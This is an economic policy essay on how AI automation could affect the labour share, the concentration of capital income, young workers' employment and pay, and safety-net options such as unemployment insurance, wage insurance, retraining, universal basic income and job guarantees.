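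Physical work may take much longer to automate than office work. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, assumes that physical tasks need more computing power to automate, since many that are easy for people are still hard for robots. In his example, the labour share falls to 50% once machines take over cognitive work in year 12, stays near there for about 80 years, and reaches zero when robots become affordable. If one essential physical task can never be automated, labour keeps half of income permanently. The dates mean little, because Bara compares the whole world's computers with only 500,000 workers and treats the computers' capacity per second as if it were their capacity per year. The constant 50% share also depends on an elasticity of exactly 1 between cognitive and physical work. With a lower elasticity, the remaining workers' share would rise as their work became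 relatively scarcer.

### The case for and against Piketty

A low labour share matters more if a few people own most of the capital. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel conclude that Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future.

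His account holds only if the elasticity is above 1, because otherwise extra capital reduces the owners' share of income. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is not highly substitutable for labour in the United States. Among the most advanced economies, those with more capital per worker tend to have lower capital shares. If capital could already grow without more workers, each improvement in technology should have permanently raised the growth rate, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady.

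Piketty's main evidence was that Britain and France had less capital in the mid-twentieth century and that capital's share of income dipped instead of rising. Trammell and Patel respond that capital was heavily regulated at the time. They also cite Matthew Rognlie, who found that the capital stock and the capital share moved in opposite directions once he excluded housing and accounted for depreciation and price changes. The case against Piketty on the past is strong, but the evidence comes from a time when machines needed people to run them, so it can't rule out a higher elasticity for machines that don't.

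If nearly all income came from capital, the distribution of income would follow the distribution of wealth. Economists often measure inequality in both with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the US figure at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. They first gave 0.83 for wealth, but corrected it after the bank UBS took down the report it came from. The figure is above 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1% of households own 54% of those shares, and the poorest half own 1%.

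Share ownership is probably a better guide than total wealth to who would gain from automation. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. An ordinary house adds nothing to the production of robots or chips. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

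Differences in saving would widen the gap further. Suppose two families have equal fortunes that earn 10% a year, and one reinvests 80% of the income while the other reinvests 40%. After 50 years the first family is 6.6 times as rich. In today's economy both would also have salaries, and faster saving by the rich would push returns down and wages up, which would limit the gap. Full automation would remove these limits, and people without an inheritance could no longer build wealth in the usual way, by saving part of their pay.

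The rich also tend to earn higher returns, partly because new companies often grow fastest while they are still private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, according to Trammell and Patel. They attribute the rise mainly to the growing value of things like proprietary technology, which small investors can't easily assess. They concede that AI could make such firms easier to value and small savings easier to pool, so the advantage of the rich might shrink.

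### Whether capital would keep growing

The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could raise the capital share, perhaps to 70% or 80%, but doubts that it would reach 100%. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) points out that reaching 100% would require both an elasticity above 1 and investors who find it worthwhile to keep adding machines forever.

Suppose machines in the earlier economy with an elasticity of 2 earn 20% a year before depreciation. Investors need 12%, of which 8% replaces worn-out machines and 4% compensates them for waiting. The return falls as capital builds up, and reaches 12% when capital per worker has grown ninefold. Capital then stops growing, with the labour share at one third. But the return never falls below 8%, so if machines lasted longer and investors needed only 7%, capital would keep growing and the labour share would shrink towards zero.

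Albrecht argues that AI makes the required return much higher because chips lose value as soon as better ones appear. With 30% depreciation and 3% to compensate investors for waiting, machines would have to earn 33% a year forever. But chips become obsolete because the same money buys better ones, so a firm that spends a constant amount on replacements still ends up with more computing power. As long as chips keep improving, the return on each new dollar invested can stay high even while old equipment loses value. A shortage of land or energy would be a more convincing reason for capital to stop growing.

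He is also wrong that labour becomes worthless if machines are perfect substitutes for it. In Restrepo's example of an accountant, if a perfect substitute costs $30,000, the accountant's work is still worth $30,000. The labour share goes to zero only if capital keeps growing.

Trammell and Patel want a progressive global tax on capital, and Albrecht's best objection is that workers would end up paying for it through lower wages. In the ninefold example, the wage settles at $108,000 without the tax. Suppose the government taxes capital income after depreciation at 30%. Investors who insist on keeping 4% now need 5.7% before tax, so capital per worker stops growing at 4.4 times its original level and the wage settles at $86,400. The tax raises about $15,100 per worker, but each worker loses $21,600 in wages, so workers would be worse off even if they received all of the revenue.

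This result depends on the extreme assumption that investors refuse to accept a lower return, and it does not hold under full automation. When machines replace workers one for one, the wage no longer depends on how much capital there is, so taxing capital slows growth without lowering pay. The objection is therefore strongest during the transition, when wages still depend on investment, and a finance ministry would have to deal with that period first.

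### Demand for human work

Full automation in Trammell and Patel's sense is possible even if people still do some jobs, as long as customers regard the machine's version as a fairly close substitute and so don't shift their spending to the human one as machine-made goods get cheaper. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts that customers will see the two as close substitutes. He expects people to keep wanting human art, company and entertainment because they come from people. He also notes that farming employed 81% of American workers in 1810 and employs about 1% now, while new and better-paid kinds of work appeared.

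The history of farming is weak evidence here, since people moved into jobs that machines couldn't do. The preference for human work is a better argument. Korinek and Suh similarly find that wages could keep growing even after full automation became technically possible, if society reserved enough jobs, such as priest and judge, for people.

How much workers would earn from this depends on how much the owners of capital spend rather than save. Suppose a fifth of consumption goes to services provided by people. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, 56% of output is saved in the long run, so workers would receive a fifth of the other 44%, or about 9% of income. Their pay could still rise if the economy grew fast, but 9% of income would not be enough to support a tax system that relies on wages.

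Thompson also asks why anyone would care who owns the robots if every material need were met. But people without capital or a saleable skill would still need some claim on what the robots produce, unless prices fell low enough to make that unnecessary. That may not happen, because land and energy would still be scarce.

### Whether people would keep their property

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, says that Trammell and Patel's conclusion clearly follows from their premises, but that they leave several important premises unstated. The conclusion requires that humans remain the main owners of capital, make sensible investment decisions in competition with much more capable AI, and live under a legal system that respects property claims of any size. He finds this combination implausible. If AI systems could own property, the best returns would go to them, and humans' share of wealth would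 shrink. If they couldn't, ordinary business would become difficult in an economy run by AI.

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive, and that redistribution might even become easier because governments would no longer need to reward hard work. Mowshowitz replies that voters would have little power once neither the economy nor the military needed them. He worries less about inequality itself than about great wealth turning into political power. He would happily live in a world where other people owned galaxies, as long as he was safe and rich.

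Growth models take property rights as given, so they can't show whether those rights would survive full automation. A ministry has to make the same assumption, because taxes, public funds and cash payments all need a state that can enforce its laws. If that assumption fails, economic policy can't repair the damage. As long as it holds, voters could still tax the winners, and extreme inequality would result from their choosing not to or from capital escaping the tax.

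### From software to hardware

Even if capital receives nearly all income, the companies that make AI models may not keep it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) works out who would receive the income in the long run. It separates AI software from physical capital, which includes chips and robots as well as ordinary machines and buildings. It assumes that production needs both physical capital and a person or program to direct it.

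| Long-run share of income | Physical capital | Human work | AI software |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI remains a tool | Part | The rest | 0% |
| AI fully automates some essential tasks | Part | The rest | 0% |
| AI fully automates all essential tasks | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the first two rows, human work is scarce and software is plentiful, so workers keep a substantial share and inequality returns towards its earlier level. In the third row, software can do all the directing and can be copied onto any suitable hardware. Chips, robots and factories take much longer to build, so they replace labour as the scarce input.

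The formula from the start of this section shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose physical capital earns 40% of income, the work of directing it earns 60%, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. If the supply of that work grows tenfold relative to physical capital, its share of income falls to 13% and the share of physical capital rises to 87%.

Growiec and colleagues think software's share of income could still soar before hardware becomes the limiting factor. Inequality could overshoot at the same time, because AI ownership is even more concentrated than ownership of other capital. A tax on AI software might therefore raise a lot of money at first and very little later.

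Their conclusion depends on each input earning roughly what it contributes. A company whose model had no close rival could charge more, and its software might keep a large share of income while the monopoly lasted. Korinek and Suh expect computing power to earn very high returns at first, then the same return as any other capital once firms have built enough of it. Only things that firms can't make more of, such as land and minerals, would remain scarce. Growiec and colleagues leave these out of their model, and Trammell and Patel put natural resources' current share of world income at no more than about 5%.

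## Checking the scenarios against the data so far

By late 2026, most American economic statistics still looked normal. Productivity was growing at its usual pace, and unemployment had fallen over the year. But labour's share of income was the lowest on record, and young people in jobs exposed to AI were doing much worse than other workers. Economists disagree about how far AI is responsible for either.

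### The national figures

Output per hour in American business rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates vary a lot, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports 4.9% for the same quarter of 2025. Over a full year, output per hour rose 2.1%, according to the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, close to the average of 2.0% a year since late 2019 in The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds*.

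AI's contribution would be hard to see in these figures even if the scenario model were right. In the model, AI was doing 1.4% of the economy's work in mid-2026. With the gains the model assumes at the start, that raises productivity by a total of 0.25% to 0.4%, or about 0.1 percentage points a year since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

The labour share has moved more. It fell from 53.8% in the last quarter of 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The first estimate for that quarter was 52.9%, which Nordqvist (2026), in *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*, described as the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share probably fell again in the third quarter, because unit labour costs fell at an annual rate of 0.7% and prices would have had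 to fall as fast to keep the share steady. On a broader measure from the Commerce Department, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of national income in the third quarter. 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

A one-point fall in the labour share in six months is about twice as fast as in the substantial scenario. But in the model's starting values, AI does half to three quarters of its work without a worker, and new tasks make up for half of what people lose. With those values, AI would have lowered the labour share by only 0.2 to 0.3 points since it arrived. Either most of the recent fall has other causes, or AI is replacing people faster than in the model.

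Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Among people with a degree it fell from 2.9% to 2.4%, which is hard to reconcile with mass displacement of office workers. But the overall rate fell because the labour force shrank by about a million, while employment fell by only 123,000.

Unemployment is a poor warning sign because hiring could weaken a lot without pushing up the rate. The economist Dean Baker, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), says that with net immigration near zero, even 47,000 new jobs a month would keep unemployment from rising. Employers had added an average of 67,000 jobs a month over the previous year, then cut 6,000 in November. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slowdown to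 high interest rates and inflation, which could explain it without AI. Average hourly pay rose 3.0% over the year, not adjusted for inflation.

GDP has a different problem, because building a data centre adds to it whether or not anyone finds a good use for the computers. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that construction has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. This is small for such a large boom because most of the money is spent on imports. Adding the effect of the stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

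### Capability has outrun use

AI's abilities have changed far more than any of these numbers. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

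Over roughly the same period, the share of US businesses using AI rose from 18% to about 25%. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports the newer figure from the Census Bureau's survey and puts the share above 60% in computing and publishing.

The gap has ordinary explanations. Many salaried jobs, unlike freelance projects, have no written brief or finished product. An agent that succeeds 41% of the time still fails on most projects, so someone has to check all of its work. But if firms take a year or more to put a new system to work, the employment data for 2026 mostly reflect systems that could complete almost none of these projects. The small effects so far are weak evidence of how current systems will affect employment.

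### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most prominent evidence of harm comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms that together employ more than 26 million US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million of these workers each month, at a fixed set of firms, up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to language models, then compares employment with November 2022 levels.

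Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%. In the other three it rose by about 10%. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would stand at 110% of their starting level instead of 89%, so they are 19% short. The same calculation gave 15% with data up to July 2025. (Earlier versions of the paper led with 13% and 16%, but those came from a different method.)

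Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms are hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs rather than pushing them out, since the rate at which young people leave those jobs has fallen at least as much as in other jobs. The losses are concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, while employment is flat or rising in jobs where they mostly use it for help.

This age group makes up less than 10% of the sample, so even if AI caused the entire gap, the missing jobs would come to at most about 1.2% of total employment.

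AI may not have caused all of it. Interest rates began to rise a few months before ChatGPT arrived, and people can often do exposed jobs from home, where beginners may be harder to train. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for such differences between occupations.

| Adjusting for | Employment growth, ages 22–25, most exposed group compared with least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
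| Working from home | −15 points |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points, not statistically significant |

Interest rates explain almost nothing here, although the measure of sensitivity to them comes mainly from goods-producing industries and may miss their effect on office work. Adjusting for education makes a much bigger difference. The adjusted figure is the better guide to AI's effect if the pandemic damaged students' skills. But if AI is good at exactly what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate. The data don't show which explanation is right.

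The timing is also inconclusive. Relative to the least exposed jobs, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic, then returned to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022. It has since fallen another 17 points, so the decline is more than the end of a boom. But *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a separate study by Tucker, which found that early-career hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release. Few firms could have adopted ChatGPT that quickly, and after adjustment some of the decline may have started before the release.

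More seriously, ADP's clients may not represent the country. The sample has too many large firms and too many exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where it could have been zero. The national effect may therefore be much smaller than the headline figure.

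### Why other studies find less

Danish records show no effect of chatbots on pay or hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations and linked their answers to monthly government records up to December 2024. They compared how outcomes changed for workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots and for those that didn't, a method called difference-in-differences. Most employers in these occupations had chatbot initiatives, and workers reported that the tools made them more productive.

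The first version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* ruled out average effects larger than 1%, as FlowingData (2025) reported. A later abstract under the same title rules out effects above 2% two years after adoption, including in early-career jobs. It also links adoption to people changing occupation, with no net change in pay or hours.

The Danish data end 18 months before the American data, but that can't explain the whole disagreement, because the gap in ADP's records was already large in 2024. The Danish study also compares employers that adopted AI with those that didn't, while the American study compares occupations. If AI made every employer cautious about hiring junior accountants, adopters and non-adopters would both hire fewer, and the Danish comparison would show no effect. Comparing accountants with cooks would show the fall, but would also include the effects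 of anything else that had hurt accountants. AI's effect may also differ between the two countries.

The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks how the share of workers in each occupation has changed since ChatGPT's release. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, members of the team write that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the jobs most at risk, but they found broad stability after 33 months. The lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found the mix of occupations changing slightly faster than in the past, but the change began before generative AI spread. A later update found that time spent unemployed was also stable for workers from exposed jobs, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

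These results are compatible with the payroll study, because a shortage of jobs for 22-year-olds barely changes an occupation's share of all workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find no widespread job losses.

Researchers also measure exposure in different ways. Ratings of what a language model could do include many tasks for which nobody uses one. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) combines such ratings with records of how people use Claude and gives more weight to automated use. The choice of measure probably doesn't explain the payroll result, because young people's employment in the most exposed group fell by 10% to 13% on five alternative measures.

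*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, uses records of Claude use across 321 occupations. It finds that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in highly exposed occupations, with no effect on employment, the reverse of the payroll study. But the losses fall mainly on low-paid service workers, while top earners show no significant effect. That pattern is odd for a technology used so much in offices, and it could reflect the end of the large pay rises that low-paid workers got after the pandemic.

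*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, is more convincing on pay. Among new graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. ADP's records show little change in base salaries, though they omit bonuses and shares. Both findings can be true if AI reduces young people's pay by keeping them out of better-paid jobs while salaries in those jobs change little.

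### Small effects fit both scenarios

Korinek and colleagues point out that muted effects could mean either that AI's impact will stay modest or that the economy is at the very beginning of a much more extreme change. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that different causes would produce the same data.

The problem could last for some time because the scenarios diverge late. With a gain of 0.45 in logs, the extra work AI does in the extreme scenario would put productivity only about 0.3% above its level in the modest scenario at the start of 2027. That is less than a third of the ordinary growth in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A year later the difference would be 1.4%, or roughly eight months of normal growth. Productivity data are therefore unlikely to distinguish the scenarios before 2028, and can do so after that only if nothing else disturbs the data.

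The fall in hiring of young workers is also consistent with more than one scenario. AI could close off some entry-level jobs and then stop improving, or it could keep improving and cause similar job losses among experienced workers.

### What would tell them apart

Some indicators might give an earlier or clearer answer than GDP, but none is reliable alone.

| Indicator | Sign of an extreme path | Delay | Main weakness |
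|---|---|---|---|
| Automated share of AI use | Rises towards 90% | Months | Depends on which users the data cover |
| Time to re-employment | Displaced workers search for much longer | Six months or more | Misses people who give up or never start |
| Labour share | Falls by about four points a year | About five weeks, then revisions | Falls for other reasons too |
| Return on capital | Rises well above normal | Several months | Can stay flat if investment keeps up |
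| Machines producing machines | Output of chips and robots grows with few extra workers | Probably years | No standard measure |

The automated share is the quickest indicator to respond, but the best-known series covers only Claude. Its March 2025 release included only the consumer app. Later releases added use through the programming interface, where automation is more common, and that change alone could raise the overall share.

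Re-employment times come from monthly surveys, but workers count as long-term unemployed only after 27 weeks without a job. In November 2026 they made up 28.0% of the unemployed. Another 5.5 million people wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed, mostly because they had stopped looking. Re-employment times track people who have lost a job, so they would also miss much of the harm to young people, who may not get hired in the first place.

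In the model, the return on capital rises only while capital is scarce, so a flat return can't rule out an extreme scenario. A high return is also ambiguous, because a chip company's profits, for example, may come from a monopoly rather than scarce capital.

The ability of machines to produce more machines matters most for wages in the long run, but there is little sign of it in American factories. Manufacturing productivity rose at an annual rate of 0.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and manufacturers have added 117,000 jobs since December 2025. Much of the equipment for data centres comes from abroad, though, so a ministry would also need figures from the countries that make it.

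Shenk suggests watching three other things: whether AI spreads into regulated work such as health care, whether research output starts to grow with computing power instead of the number of researchers, and whether pay gaps between occupations narrow. In May 2026 he saw neither pay gaps narrowing nor scientific productivity rising. A change in research output would take years to show up in patents and clinical trials. Pay responds faster, but pay gaps can also narrow for reasons other than AI. With net immigration near zero, builders' wages could catch up with office wages because builders are scarce, and the data would look much like the start of the extreme scenario.

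## Supporting people who lose work or wages

Some people who lost work to AI would face a hard move to another job, often a worse-paid one. Others might lose their earning power for good, because no employer would pay a living wage for anything they could do. Insurance can support the first group through the move because they will earn again, but it can't support people who never will.

The labour economist Ioana Marinescu, a member of Anthropic's economic advisory board, proposes two policies in *Resilient by Design* (2025), an essay for Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2*. Her "AI Adjustment Insurance" would give displaced workers longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance for a limited time. Her "Digital Dividend" would be a small cash payment to everyone, funded by a tax on the digital sector, and governments could enlarge it if jobs became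 permanently scarce.

She wants both in place early because legislation is slow and people may be more willing to share before they know who the winners will be (empiricrafting, *Ioana Marinescu on insuring workers*).

### Unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance replaces part of a worker's pay for a limited time, up to 26 weeks in most US states. It covers only a small part of what a displaced worker can lose. Someone earning $60,000 a year who spends six months out of work loses $30,000 in pay, and the insurance might replace half of it. If they then take a job at $48,000 and the pay gap lasts 20 years, they lose another $240,000, none of which the insurance replaces.

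These numbers are realistic for people who had been in their jobs a long time. The Hamilton Project (2023) estimates that they typically lose 15% to 25% of annual earnings for the rest of their working lives, or about $220,000 in total. The loss is much larger for those who have to change industry or occupation, as many office workers would. A Chicago Fed article, *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, also attributes most of the loss to lower pay in the next job.

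The American unemployment insurance system also copes badly with sudden surges in claims. When the pandemic shut businesses in 2020, new weekly claims rose from 211,000 to 6.6 million. NELP's *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026) recounts that Congress had to create three emergency programmes to cover more people, extend benefits and raise payments.

Senate Democrats introduced a bill in October 2026 to fix some of these problems in advance. It would set national minimum standards, cover more kinds of workers and allow benefits to last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). In the extreme scenario for 2030, unemployment reaches 11.9%, so the extension would apply. In the substantial scenario it reaches only 4.6%, so cognitive workers would get no extra weeks even though their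 unemployment rate has risen by more than half.

Marinescu argues that the usual objection to longer benefits, that they weaken the incentive to find work, matters much less when jobs are scarce. If 100 people apply for 20 vacancies, employers will fill all 20 even if some applicants search less hard. She says her research found this during the pandemic.

A more serious gap is that unemployment insurance benefits are tied to contributions based on past wages, as Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out. Graduates who never got a first job have no wages to insure, and the clearest sign of harm so far is that firms are hiring fewer 22- to 25-year-olds into jobs exposed to AI.

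### Wage insurance

Wage insurance replaces part of the pay people lose when they move to a lower-paid job, a loss that unemployment insurance does not cover. The United States offered it to workers aged 50 and over through Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It paid half the difference between the old wage and the new one for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000. Someone who had earned $50,000 and took a job at $40,000 received $5,000 a year. This raised their income from the new job to $45,000 while the subsidy lasted, which gave them more reason to accept it.

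Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used the age limit to measure the effect of wage insurance. They followed 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms and compared those who lost their jobs just before turning 50 with those who lost them just after. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, so they repeated the comparison at firms where the government had refused workers trade assistance, and subtracted that difference from the first.

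Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but the effect disappeared after four. Over those four years, they earned $18,000 more, excluding the subsidy, than workers just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630 on average. Almost all the gain came from returning to work sooner, and Hyman and colleagues found no sign that people settled for lower wages. The extra taxes and the savings on unemployment benefits more than paid for the subsidy.

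This evidence is unusually good for a labour market programme, but the programme was very small. Fewer than 0.3% of people making new unemployment claims were eligible, and employers didn't know which ones. If every displaced worker had wage insurance, employers could offer lower wages because the government would make up part of the difference. Insured workers might also take jobs that other people would have had, in which case total employment would rise by less than the study implies.

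The old rules would also exclude many people AI might displace. Only workers earning up to $50,000 in their new job qualified, so a programmer whose pay fell from $150,000 to $90,000 would have received nothing. Similar schemes have failed because of such eligibility rules. Canada tested a more generous subsidy, covering 75% of the pay gap, but offered it only to people who found full-time work within 26 weeks, which few did. More than 40% of the eligible Americans who found new jobs took longer than 26 weeks.

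Wage insurance also helps only people who can find new jobs. If wages adjusted slowly in the extreme scenario, up to 24% of cognitive workers would have no new wage to top up.

### Retraining

Trade Adjustment Assistance also paid for training and extended unemployment benefits for those who took part. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022 after 60 years. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) reviews the evaluations, and the two most important disagree. The research firm Mathematica reported in 2012 that each participant cost society a net $53,802, largely because people earned so little while they trained. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* found that workers approved for the programme earned $50,000 more over ten years than they otherwise would have.

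Hyman's result is more convincing. Mathematica compared participants with other unemployed people, who may have differed in unrecorded ways, and followed them for only four years around the Great Recession. Hyman had records for 300,000 workers and used the fact that some government investigators approved many more applications than others, so chance partly decided who got help. But the gains he found faded over time, except in states where training lasted longer.

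It's hard to say whether training or wage insurance is the better use of money, because the wage insurance study follows people around 50 for four years, while Hyman's training study follows workers of all ages for ten. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) reports that the long-run effects on jobs and pay may have been similar in Virginia. For a 58-year-old, wage insurance seems more sensible because there is less time to earn back the cost of a course.

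Retraining workers for an AI economy is especially hard because someone has to guess which jobs will last. In the scenario model, electricians fare better than accountants, but robots could reverse that a few years later. Past programmes offer little guidance. None has tried to retrain large numbers of lawyers, and *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) notes that the main federal scheme rarely places vulnerable workers in the well-paid sectors where exposure to AI is concentrated.

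### Deciding who lost a job to AI

Trade Adjustment Assistance failed mainly because it reached so few people. In its first six years, the government received 26 applications and approved none. The approval rate later fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in 1981, after the Reagan administration took a stricter approach. Chinese imports may have eliminated two million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s, yet from 2004 to 2006 the programme covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training.

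A scheme for workers displaced by AI would have to determine whether AI caused their job losses, which is even harder than determining whether imports did. Imports are recorded at the border, but a firm that lays off 200 people might be adopting AI, losing customers, or blaming AI to please investors. Marinescu suggests checking whether the worker's occupation is highly exposed to AI and whether the firm has recently bought AI software. She accepts that some decisions would be wrong.

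The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* proposes improving unemployment insurance for everyone, without testing whether AI caused the job loss, because nobody knows which workers AI will hurt. Leibenluft takes a similar view. He would make most support available to all displaced workers and add a little for those with special difficulties, partly because it would be perverse to treat a well-paid worker displaced by AI better than a low-paid one laid off for another reason.

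The case for a general scheme looks strong. A general scheme costs more because it also helps people who would have lost their jobs anyway, but those people need help just as much. It avoids the delays and disputes that kept trade assistance from reaching most of the people it was meant for.

### If the jobs don't come back

No form of insurance works if the loss is permanent and widespread. The American safety net would then leave large gaps, because much of it depends on having a job or looking for one. Governments have four main ways to fill those gaps.

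| | Who gets help | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income (UBI) | Everyone | Nobody has to apply or prove need | Very large sums pass through the budget |
| Negative income tax | People on low incomes | Can give the same final incomes with a smaller budget | Needs up-to-date income records |
| Job guarantee | Anyone who takes a public job | Produces something useful | Useful jobs may run out |
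| Free public services | Everyone who uses them | Protects people when prices rise | Leaves other bills unpaid |

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Marinescu's Digital Dividend would be a small UBI. A sales tax on digital companies would finance a fund, and the fund's returns would be paid out to everyone. The tax could start close to zero and expand to the whole economy if there were mass unemployment.

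A negative income tax pays people whose income is below a threshold and taxes those above it. It can leave everyone with the same income as a UBI would. Under a UBI of $12,000 paid for by a 25% tax, someone who earns $20,000 receives $12,000 and pays $5,000, a net gain of $7,000. Someone who earns $80,000 receives $12,000 and pays $20,000, a net loss of $8,000. A negative income tax would send the first person $7,000 and bill the second for $8,000. Less money moves, but the tax office has to know people's incomes before it can pay them, which is a problem when someone has just lost a job.

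The economist Edmund Phelps would subsidise low wages instead, an idea that appears in Gulf Times' *The AI age requires inequality insurance*. The subsidy would reward work but wouldn't help people who can't find any.

A job guarantee would give work to people who lose their jobs. Under a bill that Representative Greg Casar introduced in August 2026, the government would tax AI tokens and spend the money on jobs if AI caused mass unemployment. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) lists housing construction, infrastructure, childcare and elder care as the areas that would benefit.

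Guaranteed jobs could be much cheaper than a UBI. At an unemployment rate of 11.9%, about 20 million Americans would be out of work. If each public job cost $50,000 a year, including supervision and materials, employing them all would cost $1 trillion a year, about 3% of today's GDP. The cost would grow if people left worse private jobs to join. A harder problem would be finding useful work for them once machines could do jobs such as building houses. Care jobs might last longer, since many people would rather have a human look after their children or parents.

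Free services can protect people from price rises that would erode a cash payment. If everyone got an extra $1,000 a month and rents rose as a result, landlords would end up with part of the money, but a tenant in free housing would lose nothing. In the United States, health care is the obvious service to start with, because so many people lose their insurance when they lose their job. An opinion piece in the Miami Herald calls health insurance the main obstacle to any long-term unemployment programme. AI could also make some services, such as tutoring, much cheaper to provide. People would still need cash for anything that wasn't provided free.

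### What the cash trials found

Researchers have tested regular cash payments in many places. Four trials stand out for their size, length or design.

| Trial | Who was paid | Payment | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch, Texas and Illinois, 2020–2023 | 1,000 adults on low incomes, aged 21–40 | $1,000 a month for three years | 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week |
| Germany, 2021–2024 | 107 people living alone, aged 21–40 | €1,200 a month for three years | No change in employment |
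| Finland, 2017–2018 | 2,000 unemployed people, aged 25–58 | €560 a month for two years | About six more days of work in the second year |
| GiveDirectly, Kenya, from 2018 | All adults in 44 villages | About $22.50 a month for twelve years | No overall fall after two years |

The OpenResearch trial's comparison group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) reported that the larger payment lowered labour market participation by two percentage points. Recipients' income, excluding the payments, fell by about $1,500 a year, or roughly 12 cents for each dollar they received. Their partners also worked less. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure, and they didn't move into better jobs.

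The German trial compared 107 recipients with 1,580 people who got no payment. *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard and colleagues, 2025) found no effect on whether people had a job, but with so few recipients, the trial could easily have missed a small effect.

In Finland's basic income trial, the payment was about as large as the unemployment benefit it replaced, so the trial mostly tested what happens when unemployed people no longer have to look for work and can keep the money if they find some. Recipients worked slightly more than other unemployed people, by six days, and were more satisfied with their lives. But the government tightened the rules for other unemployed people in the second year, so the payment may not have caused the extra work.

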